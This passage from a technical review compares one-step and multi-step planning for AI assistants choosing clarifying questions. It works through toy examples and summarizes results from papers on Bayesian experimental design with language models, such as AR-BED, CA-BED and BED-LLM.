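|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sams, two wordings | 4 | 4.26 | 4 | 4.26 |
| Two Sams, nine wordings | 4 | 1.8 | 4 | 4.43 |
| Six resorts | 0.75 | 0.897 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
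| Eight projects | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 coded documents | 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.001 | 0.78 |

Growing groups works surprisingly well in the project example. The assistant still starts by asking about project 1, because that question has a positive net value and the method considers groups only when no single question does. But it no longer stops asking after the answer. It finds that "Which project?" is useful together with the remaining questions and continues, wasting between one and three questions on average, depending on how it breaks ties.

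With the coded documents, the method fails because the 1,024 questions about single documents rank above the others, so a group would have to include all of them before it reached the question about the code. Checking every group of four questions would reveal the code's value, but there are about 48 billion such groups. EC² needs only 1,035 scores for its first choice, one for each question.

| Method | What the agent calculates | Guarantee | What it can miss |
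|---|---|---|---|
| EC² | Weight of the links each answer would cut | Average cost within a factor of 4(2 ln(1/p) + 1) of the lowest | Stakes, when to stop, intents that several actions suit |
| Hyperedge cutting | Weight of the groups of k intents each answer would cut | The same, with k in place of 2 | Stakes and when to stop; slow for large k |
| DiRECt | Combined progress on r linked problems | The same, with 2r in place of 2 | Differences in stakes above the tolerance, when to stop |
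| Growing groups | EVOI of the first two questions, first three and so on | None | Useful groups spread through the ranking, the chance to stop partway |
| Blinkered | EVOI of repeated questions about one detail | Only in special cases | Questions about different details that work together |

The first three methods are hard to use in an agent built on a language model because they need a list of possible intents and a reliable judgement about which action suits each one. They may also rule out an intent after a single mistaken prediction of what the user would say. The group methods can use the same simulated answers as REVOIR. Checking every pair of ten candidate questions would mean valuing 45 pairs, each with several combinations of answers, which takes a lot of computation but far less than planning a whole dialogue.

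## How often questions depend on one another

The one-step rule does badly with the resorts and the coded documents because their questions are useful only in combination. Planning the whole sequence is worth recommending for ordinary requests only if such questions are common and hard to get around.

Some kinds of dependence help the one-step rule, so dependence alone doesn't show that planning the whole sequence is better. In *Leveraged Learning*, Chernowitz (2026) describes a learner who must predict the answers to two yes/no questions and knows in advance that the answers differ, so learning one answer reveals the other. The learner receives 1 bit but resolves 2 bits of uncertainty, if the uncertainty about each answer is counted separately. Chernowitz calls this ratio leverage.

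An assistant is in the same position when a user wants exactly one of two attachments. Both questions are equally good at the start, and either answer leaves nothing more to ask, so looking further ahead can't improve on the one-step rule. Planning can help only when questions depend on each other in the opposite way, with one answer making another question more valuable.

### When the agent can ask anything

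Suppose the agent has to identify one of many equally likely intents, the user always answers correctly, and the agent can ask whether the intent is in any group it chooses. Each question can then split the remaining intents almost evenly and gain nearly 1 bit, whatever the agent asked before. An early question can't make a later one much more informative, because every question already gains close to the maximum.

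Loxley and Cheung applied dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last question, to a game of guessing a whole number. The best plan was to keep halving the range, as the one-step rule does. They also applied it to finding one heavy ball among four with a two-pan balance, and found two solutions that take at most two weighings. One starts by weighing one ball against another, which identifies the heavy ball immediately half the time. The other starts with two balls on each side and always needs a second weighing. The one-step rule leads to the first solution, which is more convenient.

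This changes when the list of questions is limited. Suppose a user wants one of ten equally likely reports, and the assistant can ask two of the three questions in the table below. Five are about London, and all of those are text documents from this year. The other five are a spreadsheet from this year, and two text documents and two spreadsheets from last year.

| First question | Reports for yes and no | Information from the first answer (bits) | Information from two answers (bits) | Chance of then naming the right report |
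|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it about London?" | 5 and 5 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 30% |
| "Is it from this year?" | 6 and 4 | 0.97 | 1.76 | 40% |
| "Is it a spreadsheet?" | 3 and 7 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 40% |

An agent that maximizes information gain asks about London first. If the user says yes, the other two questions are useless, because all five London reports have the same date and format. Asking about the year first leaves a useful second question after either answer. None of these pairs of questions is complementary when measured in bits, so planning can help an agent that maximizes information gain even without complementarity, although the benefit here is modest. The questions about the year and the format are complementary when measured by EVOI. Either answer alone raises the chance of naming the right report from 10 to 20 per cent, and the two together raise it to 40 per cent.

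A language model can in principle describe any group of intents, but users can't easily answer a question about an arbitrary list of reports. To ask a good question, the model has to find a property that the user will recognize. Its ability to find one may depend on which intents remain after the earlier answers.

Limits on what the agent can do next have a similar effect. The ship in Loxley and Cheung's submarine search can move only a short distance between sonar readings. On grids of up to 6 × 6 squares, a ship that chose its starting square well and then followed the one-step rule searched as efficiently as possible. On a 7 × 7 grid, a ship following the same rule could sail away from an unsearched area and then move back and forth without returning. A ship that simulated the rest of its search before each move covered the 7 × 7 grid in 23 readings and a 14 × 14 grid in 98.

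Loxley and Cheung describe this as reducing the number of measurements by about half. But they compare it with the number of squares, and each reading can cover up to five squares, so the reduction doesn't measure the benefit of planning over the one-step rule. A dialogue would resemble the larger grids only if something stopped the agent from returning to an earlier subject.

### Training a model to look ahead

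In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (October 2026), Anita Kriz and colleagues at Cambridge tested how much of the advantage of planning returns when the questions are in ordinary language. They trained a small language model, Gemma-4-E4B, to play Twenty Questions about animals, and called the result AR-BED.

At each turn, AR-BED writes out some reasoning and then asks a question. During training, GPT-5 estimates how likely each of 200 animals is to produce the answer yes, no or maybe. The reward is the expected information gain under those estimates. To train a version that looks ahead, the researchers let the current model play on for another one or two questions and use the reward

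r₁ + ½ · r₂ + ¼ · r₃

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the expected information gains of the three questions. The version that looks two questions ahead leaves out the last term, and the one-step version keeps only the first. Training covered 1,200 positions from games that GPT-5 had played. The model tried eight questions in each position and learned to prefer the ones with higher rewards. After training, it asks its questions directly, without a search.

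The simulated continuations are only approximate. They drop animals that have become unlikely, and they continue with the answer GPT-5 rates most probable instead of drawing one at random. The estimated value of a question also depends on the follow-ups the current model asks, which may be much worse than the best ones available.

Most of the paper's results come from the one-step version. In three sets of 50 games, it identified 43.3 per cent of the animals within 20 questions. It was also about 61 times faster per game than BED-LLM, which calculates information gain during the game. A separate medical version, also trained with the one-step reward, chose five questions about each patient before GPT-5 made the diagnosis. Its questions led to four more correct diagnoses than the untrained model's among 95 skin cases, and five more among 92 cases from specialties outside its training.

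The model's success depended heavily on the list of possible answers used in training. When Kriz and colleagues trained it on 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, its success rate on animals fell from 41.3 to 16.7 per cent. "Is it a mammal?" is an excellent opening question, but it earns no reward if every animal on the list is a mammal.

### A task that requires planning

The first test of lookahead uses a task designed to require it. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of choosing which facts to pay for before making a prediction, such as which medical tests to order. The one-step methods choose the fact expected to give the most information about the answer per unit of cost.

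Schütz and colleagues used real data, such as diabetes records, and also created an artificial dataset called Cube-NM to show the limits of looking only one step ahead. Some of its features only provide context, and the agent can reveal all of them with a single action. If it had to collect them over several steps, it might have to look more than two steps ahead to see the benefit of doing so.

Kriz and colleagues turned Cube-NM into a text game about 32 diseases. The game has three groups of eight tests, and a hidden context determines which group is useful. Another test reveals the context but gives no information about the disease, like the question "Which project?" in the earlier example. They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, without written reasoning, and this time gave the second question a weight of 0.9. The table shows how often the test results identified the disease, over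 all 96 combinations of disease and context.

| Tests so far | Trained on one question | Trained on two questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The model with the two-question reward learned to choose the context test first almost always. It was slightly behind the model with the one-step reward after one test and far ahead after five. Each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different gap, but the gap clearly arises because the context test earns exactly zero under the one-step reward.

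The result confirms that a language model can learn to prepare for a later question. It doesn't show how often this opportunity arises in ordinary conversation, because every game in the experiment has a hidden context and a test that reveals it.

### Twenty Questions without a built-in trap

Ordinary Twenty Questions is a better guide to how often questions depend on one another, because nobody arranged the animals to make a context question necessary. Kriz and colleagues took 20 positions from each of eight stages of the game, from the start to ten questions in. GPT-5 proposed four questions in each position, then continued the game eight times from each question, for up to five questions.

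When at most two questions had already been asked, the proposed question with the highest immediate information gain was also the best over a longer horizon only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. After eight to ten questions, this rose to 60 to 70 per cent. Planning for two questions left an average of 25.8 possible animals after two questions, compared with 28.0 when each question was chosen for its immediate gain. Planning for three left 18.0 after three, compared with 20.3.

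These are reductions of 8 and 11 per cent. A balanced yes/no question would remove 50 per cent, so looking ahead saved about an eighth of a question in the first case and a sixth in the second.

Even these small gains may be overestimates. Kriz and colleagues give no margin of error for the averages, and they apparently used the same eight continuations to choose a question and to measure how well it did. Suppose the four proposals were equally good, and the information from a single continuation had a standard deviation of half a bit. The average of eight continuations would then have a standard error of about 0.18 bits, and the proposal with the highest average would seem better than it was by about the same amount. That is more than the difference between 28.0 and 25.8 animals, which is only about 0.12 bits.

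Noise could also explain some of the disagreement early in the game, since picking one of four questions at random would match the best one 25 per cent of the time. Running new continuations for the chosen questions would show how much of the gain was real. Kriz and colleagues say the simulation suggests opportunities for lookahead but doesn't establish that any policy is optimal.

They also compared the trained models directly, from 180 positions that didn't overlap with training. This avoids choosing and measuring with the same samples. The table gives the change in average information per question relative to the one-step version, converted to bits.

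| Model | First question only | Average over two questions | Average over three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to look two questions ahead | −0.003 | +0.009 | +0.017 |
| Trained to look three questions ahead | +0.008 | +0.010 | +0.012 |

The first row shows a small loss on the first question and a gain later, as planning should produce. But the total gain over three questions is only 0.05 bits, a twentieth of what a balanced question provides. The second row is harder to explain, because a model that has learned to look further ahead has no obvious reason to do better on the first question alone. Some of these differences may come from variation between training runs, since the researchers repeated the evaluation three times but trained each model only once.

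The one-step version has more to gain from asking better single questions than from looking ahead. It averages about 0.48 bits per question over a whole game and fails to identify most of the animals in 20 questions. Questions that always split the remaining animals in half would identify one of 200 in at most eight. This comparison is a little unfair because questions late in a game have less left to reveal, but the shortfall from perfect halving is still many times larger than the gain from lookahead.

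The last test measured what the models had learned about a hidden object before they could name it. The models played Twenty Questions using 50 objects from another dataset for the game. After each turn, they used the conversation to predict the answers to 15 other questions about the object. Five were easy, five medium and five hard, depending on how common the correct answer was among all the objects. If most objects aren't edible, for example, "Is it edible?" is an easy question about a hammer and a hard one about an apple.

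After five turns, the model that looked three questions ahead was right 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.8 per cent for the two-question version and 29.7 per cent for the one-step version. The clearest gains were on medium and hard questions. By turn 20, the one-step version was slightly ahead, with 43.8 per cent against 43.4 and 43.1. The later averages include only unfinished games, so they leave out objects the models had already identified. Each model also predicted from its own conversation, so the scores reflect both the quality of its questions and its ability to use the answers.

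Lookahead therefore makes a large difference in Cube-NM and a small, uncertain one in Twenty Questions. This is moderately good evidence for the one-step rule in guessing games about familiar things, where a model can generate many reasonable questions. It is weaker evidence about requests that require the agent to act, because every version of AR-BED learns from information gain. An EVOI of 0 can make an agent stop too early, but AR-BED has no penalty for asking and never decides whether another question is worthwhile.

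### When several facts are missing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a benchmark of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In most of them, a model needs k missing facts before it can be sure of the answer, and no smaller set of facts would be enough in every case. The benchmark doesn't directly test whether questions depend on one another, because a problem can require several facts without the questions about them being complementary.

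In one of their examples, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to identify it. If the four animals are equally likely, any one of these answers raises the chance of naming the right animal from 1/4 to 1/2, and all three raise it to 1. The total gain of 0.75 equals the sum of the separate gains, so the one-step rule can identify a useful first question.

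When a rule has two conditions, asking about only one of them may not improve the decision. Suppose a shop gives a refund only if the item is unopened and the customer has the receipt, and each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. Without asking, the shop's assistant should refuse, which is right 75 per cent of the time. If it asks only whether the item is unopened, a no means it should still refuse, and a yes makes a refund only as likely to be due as not, so refusing is still as good as agreeing. The same is true if it asks only about the receipt.

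The next table compares the EVOI in these two examples and the one with the attachments. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Example | EVOI of each question alone | Sum of the separate EVOIs | EVOI of all the questions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants exactly one of two attachments | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four animals, three facts | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Refund with two conditions | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

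With a penalty of 0.02 per question, an assistant that follows the one-step rule refuses every refund, for a value of 0.75. A planner asks about one condition and, only if it holds, about the other. This takes 1.5 questions on average and has a net value of 0.97. Many services use rules like this, checking a list of conditions to decide who qualifies. As with the resorts, the assistant can also avoid the problem by asking about both conditions in one question.

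Since k counts the missing facts and not their values, a problem with k = 2 might resemble the refund example or have no complementary questions at all. The domains also differ. Huang and colleagues found that models solved nearly all of their first set of mathematics problems, partly because the missing quantities were only loosely related, so they built a harder set. The medical problems are much closer to context questions because they follow diagnostic pathways from guidelines and textbooks, where an early finding determines which examination is relevant next. In the biology problems, genes switch each other on and off in loops.

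The models' mistakes suggest that the one-step rule may do more harm by stopping too early than by choosing a poor first question. On the logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often answered before they had enough information. If a model missed the relevant facts with its first question but asked about one with its second, it went on to collect enough information almost as often as if its first question had been right. The difference was within 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models. This comparison leaves out games in which a model missed twice, so it shows only that a poor first question does little harm when the model recovers quickly. The models also chose their questions without calculating EVOI, so their early stopping isn't a direct test of the one-step rule.

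In the medical problems, models that asked in the order of the pathway reached the right conclusion more often, even among conversations that had collected every missing fact. An agent that used Bayes' rule would hold the same belief whatever order the answers came in, so this result doesn't by itself favour planning. A model that asks in the wrong order may not know the pathway, and so may also misread the answers. Order matters to a planner because a good early answer can make some later questions unnecessary.

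### Measuring real requests

None of these tests can show how common complementary questions are in real use, because the researchers chose the animals, hid the facts and decided how many problems would have two or three missing pieces. Huang and colleagues' benchmark also covers only requests that leave out facts about a case. They distinguish these from requests with several possible meanings, such as one that doesn't make clear which Sam the user means.

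A more direct measurement would compare the joint and separate values of questions about requests from an assistant's logs.

1. Take a random sample of requests, including those where the assistant asked nothing. A sample of clarifying dialogues alone would miss the cases in which it stopped before the first question.
2. For each request, list the plausible intents, the possible actions and about ten questions. Have the original users answer all ten and rate the actions, because a log contains answers only to the questions that the assistant asked.
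3. Calculate the EVOI of each question and of each of the 45 pairs, and count the complementary pairs.
4. Using the same beliefs, questions and penalties, compare the one-step rule with the best plans of two and three questions. Score both on the users' real answers, which played no part in choosing the plans.

The fourth step is needed because a complementary pair does no harm if the one-step rule finds another good question. It also detects sets of three questions that are useful together but worthless in pairs. Scoring the plans on separate answers avoids the problem in the Twenty Questions simulation, where the best of several noisy estimates tends to look better than it is.

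A sample of 400 requests could be enough. If planning improved the result for 5 per cent of them, the true share would probably be between about 3 and 7 per cent. The average improvement matters as much as the share, since rare requests with high stakes could justify planning even if common ones with low stakes didn't. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with compound questions on the list, like the one about the refund. If the advantage of planning disappeared, better questions would solve the problem with less computation than a deeper search.

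## Whether planning survives errors about the user

The second disputed point is whether planning still helps when the agent mispredicts the user's answers. Even when questions depend on one another, a plan's quality depends on how accurate those predictions are. An agent that looks five questions ahead has to predict five answers before it hears any, while an agent following the one-step rule predicts one answer and hears the real one before choosing its next question.

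### How errors add up

Suppose an agent predicts each answer correctly with probability 0.9, and its mistakes are independent. Two predictions in a row are both right with probability 0.81, and five in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Real people can be just as hard to predict. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), 42 people played a version of Battleship in which one player sees the whole board and answers the other's yes/no questions. The answers were right 92.5 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, even an agent that knew the board would correctly predict five answers in a row only 68 per cent of the time.

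This arithmetic applies most directly to an agent that plans along a single predicted branch, as AR-BED does in training when it continues with the most probable answer. A full tree has a branch for every possible answer, including the one the user gives, but the agent may assign the branches the wrong probabilities. If the predicted probabilities of yes and no are wrong by at most 0.1 for every intent, the estimated value of a one-question plan can be wrong by at most 10 per cent of the difference between the best and worst possible results. For a five-question plan, the limit is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

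Like an agent that chooses one question at a time, a planning agent can adjust after each real answer. It discards the branches that didn't happen and builds a new tree, so a bad prediction about the fifth answer matters only if it changes the first question. Both kinds of agent also carry a belief from one turn to the next, so if they misread the real answers, the errors accumulate in both.

Replanning doesn't help, though, when the user's answers look as the agent expected. For the user who answers "Which Sam?" wrongly three times in ten, the plan with two wordings had a net value of 4.26, compared with 4 for acting at once, but only because the errors were independent. If the user instead always gives the same answer to both wordings, the second answer adds no information. After hearing "Brandt" twice, the agent raises the probability of Brandt to 0.7 and sends him the report, but the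 true probability is still 0.5. The questions then bring no benefit and subtract 1.42 on average, so the plan is worth only 2.58. The agent has no reason to suspect a mistake, because it expected to hear "Brandt" twice in 21 per cent of dialogues.

If more than about 15 per cent of users repeat themselves like this and the rest make independent errors, the plan is worse than acting at once. An agent following the one-step rule avoids this loss by asking nothing, but a wrong model can hurt it too. If the agent has only one wording of the question and its model puts the user's error rate at one in ten, it asks for an expected gain of 4, but gains nothing and incurs a penalty of 1.

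Part of the objection therefore remains. The first question in a plan may be worth asking only if the user answers later questions as predicted, so a wrong model of the user can do harm in more ways. How much harm results in practice depends partly on how the agent updates its belief.

### From deleting hypotheses to weighing them

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early form of tree search for language models that ask questions. The search works from a list of possibilities, such as diseases, and treats them as equally likely.

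1. A language model proposes several questions.
2. For each question, the model divides the remaining possibilities into those that would lead to a yes and those that would lead to a no.
3. It proposes further questions after each answer, and repeats this to a fixed depth.
4. Each question in the tree earns a reward, which is highest when it splits the possibilities evenly. The method adds up the rewards along each branch and passes the results back up the tree to the opening questions.
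5. The agent asks the opening question with the highest expected reward, deletes every possibility that doesn't fit the real answer, and builds a new tree.

The reward is the information gain divided by 1 + |p_yes − p_no|/λ, where λ controls how strongly the method favours even splits. Hu and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, troubleshooting and Twenty Questions, and reported that it improved the success rate by an average of 38.1 per cent over prompting the model directly. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of looking ahead, because the method also gives the model an explicit list of possibilities and a way to score questions.

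The deletion step is a weakness. A patient with flu may have no fever. If the model has put flu on the "yes" side of "Do you have a fever?", that patient's truthful "no" deletes the correct diagnosis, and no later question can restore it, however well the agent plans.

Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *CA-BED*, kept the tree but gave each hypothesis a probability instead of deleting hypotheses. A language model estimates how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, and the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. To allow for mistakes, the agent mixes the model's estimates with a uniform distribution, giving the estimates a weight of 0.7. It stops when one hypothesis reaches a probability of 0.8 or it runs out of questions.

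They tested the method on two games, with DeepSeek-V3.2 both asking and answering the questions. One was Twenty Questions with 111 animals, objects, places and foods. The other was a set of 100 murder mysteries in which the agent interrogates five suspects. They also tried adding graded beliefs to their version of Uncertainty of Thoughts, but kept its division of the hypotheses into yes and no. All the methods in the table consider three questions at each point and look two steps ahead.

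| Method | Mysteries solved (%) | Average turns | Twenty Questions solved (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, with deletion | 29.0 | 2.7 | 60.4 | 7.2 |
| The same, with graded beliefs, stopping at 0.8 | 33.0 | 5.3 | 90.1 | 12.8 |
| The same, with graded beliefs and a threshold of 1 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 89.2 | 19.8 |
| CA-BED | 46.0 | 7.9 | 82.9 | 12.8 |

Tree search with deletion was hardly better than direct prompting, which used no tree and solved 27.6 per cent of the mysteries and 57.7 per cent of the Twenty Questions games. In Twenty Questions, the tree search took 7.2 turns, close to the 6.8 that perfect halving of 111 possibilities would need. Its questions were efficient, but it sometimes deleted the right answer. When it failed, the right answer wasn't among its top three candidates. A 7 per cent chance of deleting the right answer at each turn would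 be enough to produce a success rate of about 60 per cent.

Graded beliefs raised that to 90 per cent at the same depth. CA-BED's more detailed likelihoods didn't improve on this in Twenty Questions, but they may have helped in the mysteries, where a suspect's answer often fits several theories. CA-BED's lead in the mysteries falls from 13 points to 5 if the simpler method uses all ten of its turns, and with 100 cases the margin of error on each figure is about 10 points.

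Arnould and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to a stronger reasoning model and asked it for the answer. It solved 94.9 per cent of the mysteries from the direct-prompting conversations, compared with 43.0 per cent from CA-BED's. The researchers suggest that direct prompting often leads to explicit guesses about the answer, which make the answer easier to work out at the end. But the model that asked the questions under direct prompting had solved only 27.6 per cent, so it usually had the information it needed and failed to use it.

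Every tree in this comparison has the same depth, so the results show the value of treating answers differently, but not the value of looking further ahead. AR-BED comes closer to testing depth, but it trained a separate model for each depth and didn't vary how well the simulated user matched the real one.

### Good beliefs with one-step questions

A one-step agent can also do well if its belief is good. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) built an agent that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. At each turn, a language model generates hypotheses that fit the conversation. The agent then rejects any hypothesis under which an earlier answer would have been too unlikely, and treats the rest as equally probable.

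The check is necessary because language models often ignore information they have just been given. After being told that a famous person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini included Rosa Parks and Angela Davis in its list of hypotheses.

Choudhury and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time and tested each version on Twenty Questions with six language models. The next table gives averages over those models and three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and things.

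| Version | Targets identified (%) |
|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 71 |
| Ignores how uncertain the answer would be if the target were known | 58 |
| Measures uncertainty from the model's guesses about the target, instead of its predicted answers | 42 |
| Lets the model choose the question by its own judgement | 39 |
| Doesn't check hypotheses against earlier answers | 27 |
| Direct prompting | 30 |

Without the check, choosing questions by information gain did slightly worse than direct prompting. A deeper search would have the same problem, since it would look for questions that distinguish between people the earlier answers had already ruled out.

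BED-LLM also deletes hypotheses, so deletion isn't always harmful. But it rejects a hypothesis only if an answer was very unlikely under it, and the model can suggest new hypotheses at every turn. Uncertainty of Thoughts, as Arnould and colleagues ran it, didn't allow for doubt in this way.

The agent kept its advantage when a different language model answered the questions. In a second test, it asked five questions about a user's taste in films and then recommended ten films. The benefit was clearest when the agent and the simulated user came from different model families. This agrees with REVOIR's results for an inattentive user, but again there was no comparison with a planner that looks further ahead. Choudhury and colleagues accept that the best approach would choose questions for the final belief they lead to, instead of the gain from the next question, but say that this usually takes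 too much computation.

### Training the agent in advance

How an agent handles its belief also matters when it is trained to ask questions. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, wrote a Bayesian program that follows the one-step rule, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate it. The tasks were to work out a set of hidden logic circuits, recommend a film and guess one of 40 words. The trained model decoded all the circuits in 92.7 per cent of episodes, while the untrained model never did. The trained model needed 3.4 attempts to guess a word, compared with 32 for the untrained model.

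In the circuit task, a model trained on the most informative questions succeeded 42 percentage points more often than one trained on random questions. But good questions weren't enough in the film task. A model that copied only the program's questions and recommendations found the user's favourite film 8.5 per cent of the time. When it also learned to write down its belief before each move, this rose to 34.5 per cent. Without that step, the model gathered much of the information but couldn't turn it into a recommendation, as in the murder mysteries.

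More accurate calculations didn't always produce a better student. The program normally approximates Bayes' rule. When Li and colleagues used an exact version for the circuits, the student's success rate fell from 92.7 to 84.0 per cent, although the exact program made no mistakes. A more accurate version helped on films and made no difference on words. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The skill didn't transfer to a task the model hadn't practised.

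In about 2 per cent of the word games, the student left the secret word off its written list of candidates, then repeated the same wrong guess until the game ended. Real answers couldn't correct this error. The student hadn't learned how to recover because its training examples never contained a list with the right word missing. An agent that doubted its own list could have gone back and checked it. Boutilier's planner also sometimes got stuck in loops, but for a different reason. All of this happened with a simulated user who followed fixed rules and never made a mistake.

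*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on Twenty Questions through practice and reward instead of imitation. Its method, ASIG, uses two rewards. The first is the information gain of the next question. The second covers the next three questions and gives 5 points for a correct guess and −1 for anything else, with later results counting slightly less.

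The second reward can favour a question that prepares for a correct guess two turns later. At the start of a game, a correct guess within three turns is very unlikely, so nearly all the useful feedback comes from the one-step reward. This is therefore only a limited form of planning. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work.

Training more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on new animals and plants. A 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. On medical cases not used in training, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent and the larger one's from 54.1 to 54.2. The larger model also gave more confident wrong answers.

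During training, a separate language model answered the agent's questions, but the information-gain reward came from the agent's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each possible target. If those estimates are wrong, training can reward the wrong questions. The agent also learns what works with a simulated user, who may not answer as real people do.

### Where to spend the computation

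With three yes/no questions at each point, CA-BED's two-step tree has 36 branches, and a five-step tree would have 7,776. Arnould and colleagues avoid many calls to the language model by storing the estimated probability of each answer. This assumes that the probability depends only on the question and the hypothesis, which is false if users repeat their mistakes.

BED-LLM's one-step calculation is already slow. Hartmann and colleagues found that their own version took 25 to 36 times as long as their trained model. With the larger language model, their version beat the trained model on plants, but on animals it did worse than the language model did without help. The original results therefore may not carry over to another implementation or another model.

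In Battleship, Grand and colleagues gave a weak model, Llama-4-Scout, a set of sampled boards and a one-step rule for choosing between a question and a shot. Llama-4-Scout then won 67 per cent of its games against the larger GPT-5, at about 1 per cent of GPT-5's cost. The rule also allowed for wrong answers. If one answer in thirteen is wrong, a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely provides about 0.6 bits of information instead of 1. The researchers chose not to look further ahead because planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard, which makes exact solutions impractical for large problems.

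On these figures, a designer should improve the belief before increasing the planning depth. In Twenty Questions, graded beliefs added 30 percentage points at the same depth, and checking hypotheses against earlier answers added 44. Looking ahead in the same game gained the equivalent of a fraction of a question in AR-BED's simulation. The comparison is unfair to planning in one respect, because Twenty Questions has few of the preparatory questions that planning is meant to find. A better belief wouldn't help an EVOI agent at the lake, where the one-step rule fails even with perfect probabilities.

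### Testing depth and user error together

To settle the point, researchers would have to vary the lookahead depth and the accuracy of the user model independently. Every agent would have the same starting belief, candidate questions, actions and penalties. A suitable design would compare depths of one, two and three questions with each of three user models:

- one fitted to the answers of other real users
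- a language model's unaided predictions
- a deliberately overconfident model, which treats repeated mistakes as independent

The recorded answers from the study of real requests proposed in the previous section could provide the data, if the list of questions included some rewordings. Each agent would then receive answers from the same people, and the researchers could score its final action using those people's ratings, minus the penalties for its questions. If two planning depths led to different outcomes in 10 per cent of dialogues, and planning raised the success rate by 3 percentage points overall, about 870 dialogues would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller live trial would still be necessary, because people may answer a question differently depending on what came before it.

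If errors about the user are a special problem for planning, the advantage of the deeper agents should shrink as the user model gets worse, and eventually become a loss. If all the agents get worse by the same amount, the problem is poor beliefs about the user, which switching to the one-step rule won't fix. The deeper agents might also show no advantage even with the most accurate user model, in which case errors about the user wouldn't be the reason to avoid planning.
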